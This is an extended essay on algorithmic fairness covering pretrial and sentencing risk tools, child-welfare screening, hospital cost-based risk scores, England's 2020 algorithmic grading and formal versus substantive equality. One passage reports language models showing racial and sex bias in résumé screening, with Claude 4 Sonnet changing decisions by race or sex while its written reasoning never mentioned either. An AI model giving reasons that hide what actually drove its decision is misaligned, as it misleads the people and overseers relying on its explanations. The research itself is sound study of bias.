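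The *portability trap* is the assumption that a model will work in a new setting as it did in the old one. Hospitals across America bought a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an outside evaluation the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. This was a failure of accuracy, but whether a model's error rates are equal across groups depends just as much on the local population.

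The *formalism trap* is to suppose that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness. American regulators have a rule of thumb that a hiring test is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If a company hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 70% and the test is suspect. Under the law, the company may then defend the test by showing that it is related to the job, and the applicants may respond by showing that the company refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less. An engineer who defines fairness as meeting the 80% ratio leaves out both of these arguments.

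A new tool can also change the people around it, and designers who forget this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score at sentencing bears mainly on one of them, confining dangerous people. A judge who has a score for that purpose but not for the other six may come to give that purpose more weight without deciding to.

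The last is the *solutionism trap*, the assumption that the answer must involve technology. Many pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. If people miss court because they can't afford the bus or get time off work, a more accurate prediction doesn't help them get there, while a reminder and a bus ticket might. (Whether some systems should not exist at all is a larger question.)

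Some of these cases support the argument better than others. Epic's model shows that someone should retest a model wherever it is used, and most statisticians would accept that without giving up formal criteria. The formalism trap is the most serious problem for formal criteria, because more data wouldn't solve it.

### Do fairer models help?

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar criticism and adds an empirical one. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, fairness metrics can help detect a discriminatory system, but engineers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

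Hiring software is his main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products can pick good employees. Journalists testing Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants from videos, found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still waste everyone's time. It could also demean applicants, and poorer applicants suffer most because employers mostly use these tools for retail and call-centre jobs. No audit of a single tool would detect this pattern, because its data would leave out people who never have to take the test, such as software engineers.

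Narayanan traces the persistence of such harms to three causes. First, disparities are often symptoms of a badly run institution. Second, people often can't appeal, which he thinks mattered more than bias when governments used automated systems to accuse claimants of fraud. Third, the public sometimes disagrees about what is fair. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and a black resident's chance of living in a chosen neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. Someone could write a criterion to justify almost any gap they considered acceptable, but Narayanan thinks how far Amazon must make up for past segregation should be decided through democratic politics.

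The conceptual charge is that calling a model fair is a category error, and the empirical charge is that bias audits are useless. Either could be true without the other. The record on the empirical charge is mixed. Narayanan acknowledges that Amazon scrapped a biased résumé screener, and that a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He regards such cases as few and credits them to public pressure, but that pressure depended on evidence of bias.

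*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs his chapter with one by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face. Mitchell thinks that making algorithms fair is a morally important aim, but that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Her view is not quite opposed to his, and she does not advocate for formal criteria.

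### A fair tool and an inconsistent judge

To see how the framing trap works, suppose a vendor sells a court a tool that recommends detaining high-risk defendants and releasing everyone else. The vendor guarantees that the tool's false positive rates are equal across groups. Among defendants in group A who would not be rearrested, the tool labels 20% high risk, 30% medium and 50% low. In group B the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. The guarantee is true, since the tool wrongly recommends detention for 20% of these defendants in each group.

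The next table shows the share of these people whom the judge detains. It assumes that she does no better than chance at identifying which people labelled medium risk would be rearrested.

| Whom the judge detains | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at high risk, and nobody else | 20% | 20% |
| Also half of those at medium risk in both groups | 35% | 25% |
| Also half of those at medium risk in group A and a fifth in group B | 35% | 22% |
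| Also a sixth of those at medium risk in group A and half in group B | 25% | 25% |

In the second row the judge treats the two groups identically, but the rates differ because she is more cautious than the tool, and they were equal only at the tool's threshold. Treating the groups differently, as in the third row, widens the gap, though by less than her caution did. In the last row she restores equal rates, but only by being three times as hard on medium-risk people in group B. An audit of the tool would give the same result in all four rows.

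A tool can still be useful when its guarantee is broken. If the judge would have detained 45% of harmless defendants in group A and 25% in group B without the tool, the practice in the second row halves the gap. To find out whether the tool helps, someone has to compare the court with and without it.

### What judges and caseworkers did

In most American courts that use these tools, judges don't have to follow the recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* describes wide variation in how often they do. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson complained that despite heated argument there was virtually no evidence about the tools' effects on jailing, crime or racial disparities, and set out to provide some from Kentucky.

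Kentucky's tool was a simple points system, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) sets out in full. For example, a defendant who picked up a new charge while another case was pending got 7 points, and one without a settled local address got 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the risk level but not the points. In the spring of 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. In June, a new law recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

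The law changed the recommendations but not the scoring method, which gave economists an unusual chance to study the effect of the recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. After the law, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

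Albright also compared cases on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After June 2011, having 13 points instead of 14 raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points. The change of label from "high" to "moderate" and differences in criminal record at the cut-off had already accounted for 6.5 percentage points before the law. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 30–40%.

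Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. A recommendation to release shifts some of the blame away from the judge. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't include judges' motives. Whatever the reason, audits of Kentucky's scores in May and July 2011 would have examined the same scoring system, even though the court treated many people with the same score quite differently in July than in May.

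The effect on who got out of jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, whereas it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. By the beginning of 2016 more than half of the early gain had gone, according to The Intercept (2020), which also noted that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

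Stevenson found that white defendants benefited more than black ones. Narayanan recounts that this was mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Research from 2019, which The Intercept describes, found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation more often when moderate-risk defendants were black. These findings are compatible, since equal increases would leave an existing gap unchanged. But "moderate" covered scores from 6 to 13 points, so a good test of whether judges treat similar defendants alike has to match defendants on points rather than labels.

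Stevenson and Doleac also considered Virginia, where judges get risk scores at sentencing. Later research found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, although black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, consistent with a long tradition of regarding the young as less culpable. If judges had followed every recommendation, racial disparities might have grown slightly, and the biggest change would have been that more young people were incarcerated. Whether this leniency corrected the tool or defeated its purpose depends on what sentencing is for.

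Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. In randomly chosen cases, a judge saw a pretrial risk score before making the first decision about release. In the rest, the judge decided without it. Overall, the score had little effect on the decisions or on the racial differences in them. A later analysis found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool automatically would have made them worse. The results from one county may not hold nationwide, but random assignment rules out most other explanations more cleanly than the studies of Kentucky and Virginia can.

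Caseworkers can reduce the disparity that a tool would produce on its own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that if the county had followed the tool alone, its investigation rates for black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. Under the staff's actual decisions, they differed by 9. In interviews, staff said that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the tool got wrong. This is good evidence that they narrowed the gap, but a smaller gap is an improvement only if the extra cases the tool would have selected didn't need investigating.

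Discretion seems to have narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny and possibly preserved one in Kentucky. Most people are also not good at overriding algorithms. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. He thinks those judges probably had information that the tool didn't use. Nobody could have predicted any of these results from the tools' error rates.

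### The same model in a different setting

With language models, experimenters can test more directly whether fairness is a property of the model, because they can keep the model the same and change only its surroundings. Earlier researchers gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found that an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias.

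In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated these tests with little context, and the models showed almost no bias under four different anti-bias instructions. They then made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in how often three leading commercial models recommended interviews. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

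The gaps were also hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the experimenters told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. The tests also included no detailed job descriptions and no recruiter who might have ignored the model.

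This comes close to demonstrating the portability trap. An employer who relied on the simpler tests would have believed the models were unbiased, which was nearly true in the simple setting.

However, Karvonen and Marks also found a repair that did travel. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in this space correspond to race or sex. They found each direction by comparing average activations for, say, black and white applicants in an artificial dataset. Then, at every layer of the model, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. If $v$ is the activation, $u$ the direction (with length 1) and $b$ the midpoint, the new activation for a single direction is

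$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along $u$. In the four open models they modified, this reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The cost was a drop of between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

If the repair also works in other settings, it counts against the strong version of the abstraction error. The claim "this model barely responds to race" would then stay roughly true of the model from one employer to the next. It would not establish that any of those employers hires fairly. A model that ignores race can still be bad at judging who can do the job, so a test of both accuracy and bias is more useful to an employer than a test of bias alone. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in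 Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a specialised hiring model on both measures.

### Algorithms as evidence of discrimination

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defended formal testing in 2018 by comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. An applicant who suspects a recruiter of discrimination has little evidence to use. The recruiter can offer a respectable reason for the rejection, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the target variable, then change an applicant's race and run the model again. Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that for this to happen, the law has to make companies keep the records and hand them over.

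In one setting of their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. It gave respectable reasons, as a recruiter might, but the experimenters could show it the same résumé twice, which nobody can do with a recruiter who remembers the first one. Researchers do send employers fake applications, which can reveal discrimination across a labour market, but they can rarely send enough to show that a particular person discriminated.

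Scores can also expose human discrimination. Researchers could use Kentucky's risk scores to check whether judges treated black and white defendants with equal scores alike. Without the scores, a judge could always have justified a difference in treatment by saying that one defendant seemed riskier. But the scores might themselves be biased, and then the comparison would be biased too.

Narayanan largely accepts the point about detection. He agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in the scattered decisions of many officials, and quotes Rediet Abebe and colleagues on how computing can draw new attention to old social problems. Abebe and colleagues argued in 2020 that formal work can also contribute to social change by diagnosing and measuring a problem, making people state vague goals explicitly, and showing that what someone hopes to achieve with technology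 is impossible. For example, the proof that fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ gives a court reason not to believe a vendor who promises to satisfy all of them.

These are good reasons to keep testing models, and they answer the charge that the tests achieve nothing. They don't answer the charge that calling a model fair or unfair is a category error. But a thermometer is useful to a doctor even though health is not a property of thermometers. Similarly, a gap in a model's error rates can be excellent evidence about a court even if the model itself is neither fair nor unfair. Kleinberg and his co-authors could therefore accept everything Selbst and colleagues say about where fairness resides.

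The two sides disagree mainly about how much to expect from better models. In a 2018 study of bail that Narayanan cites, Kleinberg and other colleagues simulated replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime, and that racial disparities would also shrink. These are large gains, and a critic who objects to models has to explain why defendants should forgo them. But the estimates assume that the algorithm makes the decisions, and in Kentucky, where judges still made them, releases rose by 4 points out of a possible 37.

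### From prediction to outcome

Liu and colleagues try to include the human decision-maker in the mathematics. They treat a model as a change of policy and trace its effects from the prediction to the decision to the person's outcome. In a simple version, $d$ is the tool's effect on the probability of some decision about a person, and $e$ is the effect of that decision on the person's outcome. The tool's overall effect is the average of $d \times e$ over everyone. Suppose a job centre's tool leads caseworkers to send 4% of jobseekers on a different course, and the new course raises their chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. Employment then rises by 0.4 percentage points. In one large pilot of such a tool, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so $d$ was close to zero and improving the predictions would have achieved almost nothing.

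Looking at the whole path also helps explain why similar tools have such different results. Georgia State University combined predictions about struggling students with a programme of advice, and a six-year randomised trial found that graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, a system that predicted which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect. Researchers can calculate the effect separately for each group to test whether an institution left any of them worse off by introducing a tool.

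Taking this approach means accepting the charge of category error. Selbst and colleagues recommended much the same thing when they advised engineers to include at least one social element, such as a judge, in whatever they test for fairness. Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of Selbst's co-authors, both helped write the paper by Liu and colleagues. The critics reject the idea that one can establish fairness from the model alone, but they have no general objection to measurement.

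Studying the institution as well as the model is harder, though. An engineer can check a model for equal error rates in an afternoon, while a randomised trial takes years and needs a court willing to take part. The trial's results may also go out of date, because people change how they use a tool. Predictions based on how Kentucky's judges behaved in the months after the 2011 law would have been badly wrong by 2016.

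Even a perfect trial of a tool would miss some of what people mean by fairness. Suppose the trial showed that the tool led a court to detain fewer people of every race, with no increase in crime. A defendant might still complain that his hearing lasted three minutes and that nobody let him dispute the record behind his score. If the court gave him a longer hearing and reached the same decision, the outcomes in the trial would be identical. Selbst and colleagues count this kind of procedural fairness as part of the concept of fairness, but Liu and colleagues' model has no term for it unless someone records it as an outcome.

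## What the score measures and what the institution is for

Engineers can train a risk tool only on records, and a trial of the tool can count only recorded outcomes. Courts have records of arrests but not of every crime, and insurers know what a patient's care cost but not how ill she felt. Construct validity, a term from psychology and the social sciences, concerns whether a recorded quantity is a good enough proxy for what an institution cares about.

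### Measuring what nobody can observe

A construct, such as need, risk or teaching ability, is something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms described in research on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the data used to measure it.

Universal Credit is one of their examples. To work out a claimant's monthly income, the system added up the wages received in a month-long window whose dates depended on when the person had claimed. Human Rights Watch pointed out that someone earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments in one window. The system would then treat her as earning £2,000 a month and cut her benefit. The payments were recorded and added correctly, but the total was not her monthly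 income.

Moving the window by a few days would have revealed the fault. This checks reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. A model that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test scores also did badly on reliability. It gave Tim Clifford, who had taught for 26 years, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

A reliable measure can still be a measure of the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

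| Aspect | What to check |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up some other construct? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that its designers left out of it? |
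| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when an institution uses it, and is that acceptable? |

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) goes further and calls validity a prerequisite for fairness. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a lottery can be fair without measuring anything. But it is plausible for an institution that claims to choose people by need, risk or merit.

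### How a criterion inherits its target

Write $Z$ for what the institution cares about. Calibration across groups involves only the score $S$ and the recorded outcome $Y$, which may also be an amount such as a cost:

$$E[Y \mid S=s, A=a] = E[Y \mid S=s, A=b]$$

where $E$ is the average. $Z$ does not appear in this condition. Suppose insurers spend 2,000 dollars a year on each chronic illness in group A but only 1,600 in group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. Patients with predicted costs of 8,000 dollars then have four illnesses on average in group A and five in group B. The scores are perfectly calibrated for cost, yet at every score the patients in group B have 25% more illnesses.

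Separation has the same weakness, because a "false positive" is only someone the office flagged whose record doesn't show the outcome. In a welfare office, that record may be no more than an investigator's opinion. More accurate predictions don't help either. A perfect predictor of cost would satisfy both calibration and separation, even with different base rates, and still reproduce the whole gap between cost and illness.

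Records can also reflect what the institution did earlier. Coston and colleagues point out that workers who screen child-abuse calls, like those in Allegheny County, need to know what would happen to a child if nobody stepped in. Some families look safe in the records only because an investigation led to help. A model trained on those records will give similar families low scores, so the office may stop investigating the people it was helping.

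### Sick patients who cost less

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

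The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and target variable, and the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The model did not use race, and was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

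The scores were well calibrated for cost. Black patients with the median score cost 5,147 dollars on average and white patients 4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were 35,541 and 34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

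This was because black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel or take time off work, and that some black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill black patients were.

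Statistical parity ignores outcomes, so it can't inherit a bad target, but it would have been no help here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, which means they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be there. An auditor who compared only these shares might have concluded that the model favoured them. The share looks low only in comparison with how ill the patients were. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker black ones until those at the margin were equally ill, it rose to 46.5%. (The simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.)

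Several of the validity checks would have missed the problem too. Sick people do cost more, so cost has face validity as a measure of need. Comparing the model with its competitors would probably have been reassuring, because cost was the industry's usual target, and an actuaries' review of the ten most widely used tools judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A check against health records exposed the fault. The score was supposed to predict what was in those records, but nobody had used them as its target.

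The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again excluding race, to see how much the target mattered. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
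| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. This would matter to a hospital that wanted the programme to save money.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score.

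The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, its black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than its white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product. In 2022, Coston and colleagues still listed medical cost among the proxies that designers sometimes use for health.

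### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. These included A levels, which English students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to arrange grades for students who had not taken the exams.

Ofqual asked teachers to give each student the grade they thought she would have got, and to rank the students in each subject. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's report on the method, explains why it didn't simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the proportion of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more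 generous than others, so a student with a strict teacher would have lost out.

Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, for most students, replaced the grades. Its model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The school's ranking then determined who got which grade.

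Suppose Leila is the best of 20 chemistry students at a school where 10% of past students got an A and nobody got an A*. Her teacher gave her an A* and gave four others an A. If her class resembles earlier ones, the model allows only two As and no A*s, so Leila and the student ranked second get As and the other three get lower grades. Nothing Leila did in chemistry could have got her an A*, because her teacher already ranked her first.

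Ofqual had reasons for these choices. It did not give schools credit for improving because past improvement is a poor guide to future improvement. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in results for GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, in both 2015 and 2016. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had few students in a subject, because no statistical model is reliable for very small groups. But teachers tended to be optimistic, so this helped students in small classes. A student like Leila might have got her A* in a class of six.

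The model passed Ofqual's checks. In tests on 2019 data, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. Ofqual reported that the chance of getting exactly the right grade was broadly comparable to the chance that an ordinary examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. These tests assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. Even an error of one grade can lose a student their university place.

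Ofqual also tested whether the model's accuracy depended on a school's make-up, such as its proportion of girls, white students or students from deprived areas. The effects were small and often indistinguishable from zero. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overpredicted results at grade 4 or above by 1.6 points for a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals. A separate analysis of individual students' grades produced no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

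These findings are unsurprising because the model mostly reproduced each school's earlier results, including the differences between richer and poorer schools. Ofqual openly aimed to avoid widening those gaps, and by that standard the model did well. But the averages for rich and poor students can stay the same while many individuals in both groups get the wrong grade. Leila's lost A* would hardly affect these averages, especially if a weaker student from a similar background got a grade too high.

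Before the results came out, a critic warned that students would "be judged on their schools’ prior attainment and not on individual merit" (correspondence published by Schools Week, 2021). The model then lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. Both figures can be right because most reductions were by a single grade.

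The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, first insisted that there would be no U-turn, but the government gave way within days. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Later that month, MacNamara wrote in a note for the Cabinet Office, *Exam Results 2020* (2020), that the episode had damaged public confidence, particularly in the education department and Ofqual.

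### Two purposes for one grade

A-level grades have to reflect a stable national standard, so that a B means roughly the same thing to a university every year. Ofqual compares grades to a currency, and Williamson had directed it to keep their distribution close to that of previous years, as far as possible. Grades also have to certify what a particular student has achieved.

In an ordinary year, exam boards serve these purposes in different ways. Examiners mark each student's script. The boards then decide how many marks each grade requires, partly by using national statistics on students to keep standards steady. A high grade boundary might lower Leila's grade, but she would still have had the chance to earn more marks. When the government cancelled the exams, there were no scripts to mark, but the statistics were still available. Ofqual normally uses its national predictions to check a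 set of results only if they cover more than 500 students, but in 2020 its new model predicted grades for single classes.

This helps explain why a comparison with marking errors did not reassure students. An examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the student's work, and another examiner can reread it. The model's mistake about Leila comes from the results of people who left the school before her.

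However, the teachers' grades were predictions too, and few students objected to those. Students may have accepted them because a teacher had seen their coursework and mock exams, or because the grades were higher. If the reason was higher grades, the protest is weak evidence about what a grade is for. The final settlement also disadvantaged students with strict teachers and students from other years who had to compete with the class of 2020. Ofqual had warned about both problems, but these students were less visible than those whose grades had just dropped.

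Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual at the time, later admitted in Schools Week's *Ex-Ofqual chair gross miscalculation caused 2020 exams fiasco* (2021) that the regulator had known many students would get the wrong grade. He blamed the failure on a human misjudgement about "what was a reasonable and acceptable way to treat people", not on the algorithm.

### Can a better target solve the problem?

A defender of formal criteria can reply that a bad target is a technical error with a technical remedy. Calibration gave a correct answer about cost, and someone who wanted to know about illness should have tested for illness. This is a good account of the hospital case. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by running a calibration test with a different outcome, and they concluded that biases of this sort "are fixable" by changing the target, without new statistical methods. (Angelina Wang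 and colleagues are less hopeful, and treat mismatched targets as one of several objections to deciding people's treatment by prediction.)

The remedy worked partly because the hospital and the manufacturer already agreed that the programme was for patients with complex health needs. The medical records also contained measures of illness that did not depend on spending, so the researchers could compare illness with spending. Without such records, they could not have tested their suspicion.

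Even so, the data alone could not determine which target to use. Care programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost. They also help people manage chronic illnesses, which is a reason to predict those instead. Black patients make up 21.0% of the top group if the target is avoidable cost and 26.7% if it is chronic illnesses, and neither target is a mistake. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones the programme would help most. For the manufacturer's combined target, someone had to decide how much weight to give health and cost.

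The reply fits the grading case less well, because Ofqual's model was designed to predict what Ofqual wanted to know, which was the grades students would have got in their exams. Ofqual also tested the model against real exam grades. If the model could have predicted every student's grade exactly, standards would have stayed stable and most students would probably have accepted the results, though some might have said that a grade should record work they had done. So inaccuracy was a large part of the complaint.

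But nobody knew how to build such a model. According to the education magazine Tes, Jon Coles told the UK's Covid inquiry he had warned Williamson that it was impossible to model the grades accurately and that trying would cause "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Williamson said he did not recall the reply Coles attributed to him, but agreed there had been too much "groupthink" about standardising grades.

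Since some grades were going to be wrong, Ofqual had to decide who would bear the errors. More data on past exams could have helped it estimate how many errors to expect, but not decide which students should bear them. Keeping the grade distribution stable put many of the errors on strong students at schools with weak results. Using teachers' grades would have put them on students with strict teachers and on everyone who relied on grades to mean what they had meant before. Ofqual acknowledged that grading a large number of students too low would do far more harm than grading them too high. It was lenient in some decisions, and the proportion of grades at A or above rose, but it prioritized stable standards.

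An institution with several purposes can sometimes combine them in a single target. Coston and colleagues note that child welfare agencies want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and that a model trained on only one may do badly overall. Suppose one child has a 10% risk of immediate danger and a 20% risk of neglect, while another has risks of 4% and 50%. If the agency multiplies the risk of danger by a weight and adds the risk of neglect, the first child has the higher total only when the weight is more than five. Engineers can estimate these risks, but the agency has to choose the weight. Once it has, a model can apply the weight consistently and the public can criticise it.

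This is harder when people reject trading one purpose for another. Ofqual could weigh stable standards against the average accuracy of grades, but Leila objects that she deserves a grade for her own work, and steadier national results don't compensate her for losing it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure an agreed construct from disagreements about what the construct should be. They argue that the second kind are about values, and that institutions should conduct them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics that the people affected can't follow.

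In Ofqual's public consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, which included giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved, but only 54% agreed with putting more weight on statistical predictions than on teachers' grades. They answered before the results came out, when nobody could tell them which students would lose a grade.

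## Equal treatment in unequal conditions

Suppose a court chooses a prediction target that everyone accepts and has a tool that never makes a mistake. The court has 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B. If it released them all before trial, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would commit a serious crime. The tool flags exactly those 600 people, and the court detains them.

| | Group A | Group B |
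|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 100% | 100% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 0% | 0% |

Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility result, so the tool meets both separation and sufficiency. It still flags people in group A twice as often as people in group B. A defender of the court can point out that it jailed only people who would have hurt somebody and released everyone else. But suppose group A is black, group B is white, and decades of segregation helped to produce the difference in base rates. A critic can accept every number in the table, as the defender does, and still say that the court is making black people suffer for segregation a second time.

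### Formal and substantive equality

The defender relies on formal equality, which means treating people the same if they are alike in the relevant respect when the decision is made. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the perfect tool satisfies it completely. The critic wants substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that make people unequal before and after the decision. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) applies substantive equality to algorithms, drawing mainly on the legal scholars Catharine MacKinnon, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

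MacKinnon rejects Aristotle's rule in favour of "a substantive test of historical disadvantage". She sees the basic problem as a hierarchy that ranks one group below another, which leads to differences in money or respect. A gap between black and white defendants may therefore call for a remedy even if an equally large gap between two randomly chosen groups does not.

Anderson criticised luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. She argued that society blames disadvantaged people for their misfortune if it refuses to help them, and insults them if it helps on the grounds that they are inferior. She proposed looking instead at how people relate to one another, and changing the institutions that let some dominate others. Minow described a similar dilemma in law, where ignoring people's differences can preserve past disadvantages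 and special treatment can stigmatise those who get it.

Fishkin uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) extends it to automated selection. In an imaginary society, warriors get the best food and houses and all the esteem. At sixteen, everyone enters the same contest of strength and courage, and the winners become warriors. Most of the winners are warriors' children, who have eaten well and trained with their parents for years. The contest may predict with complete accuracy who will fight well.

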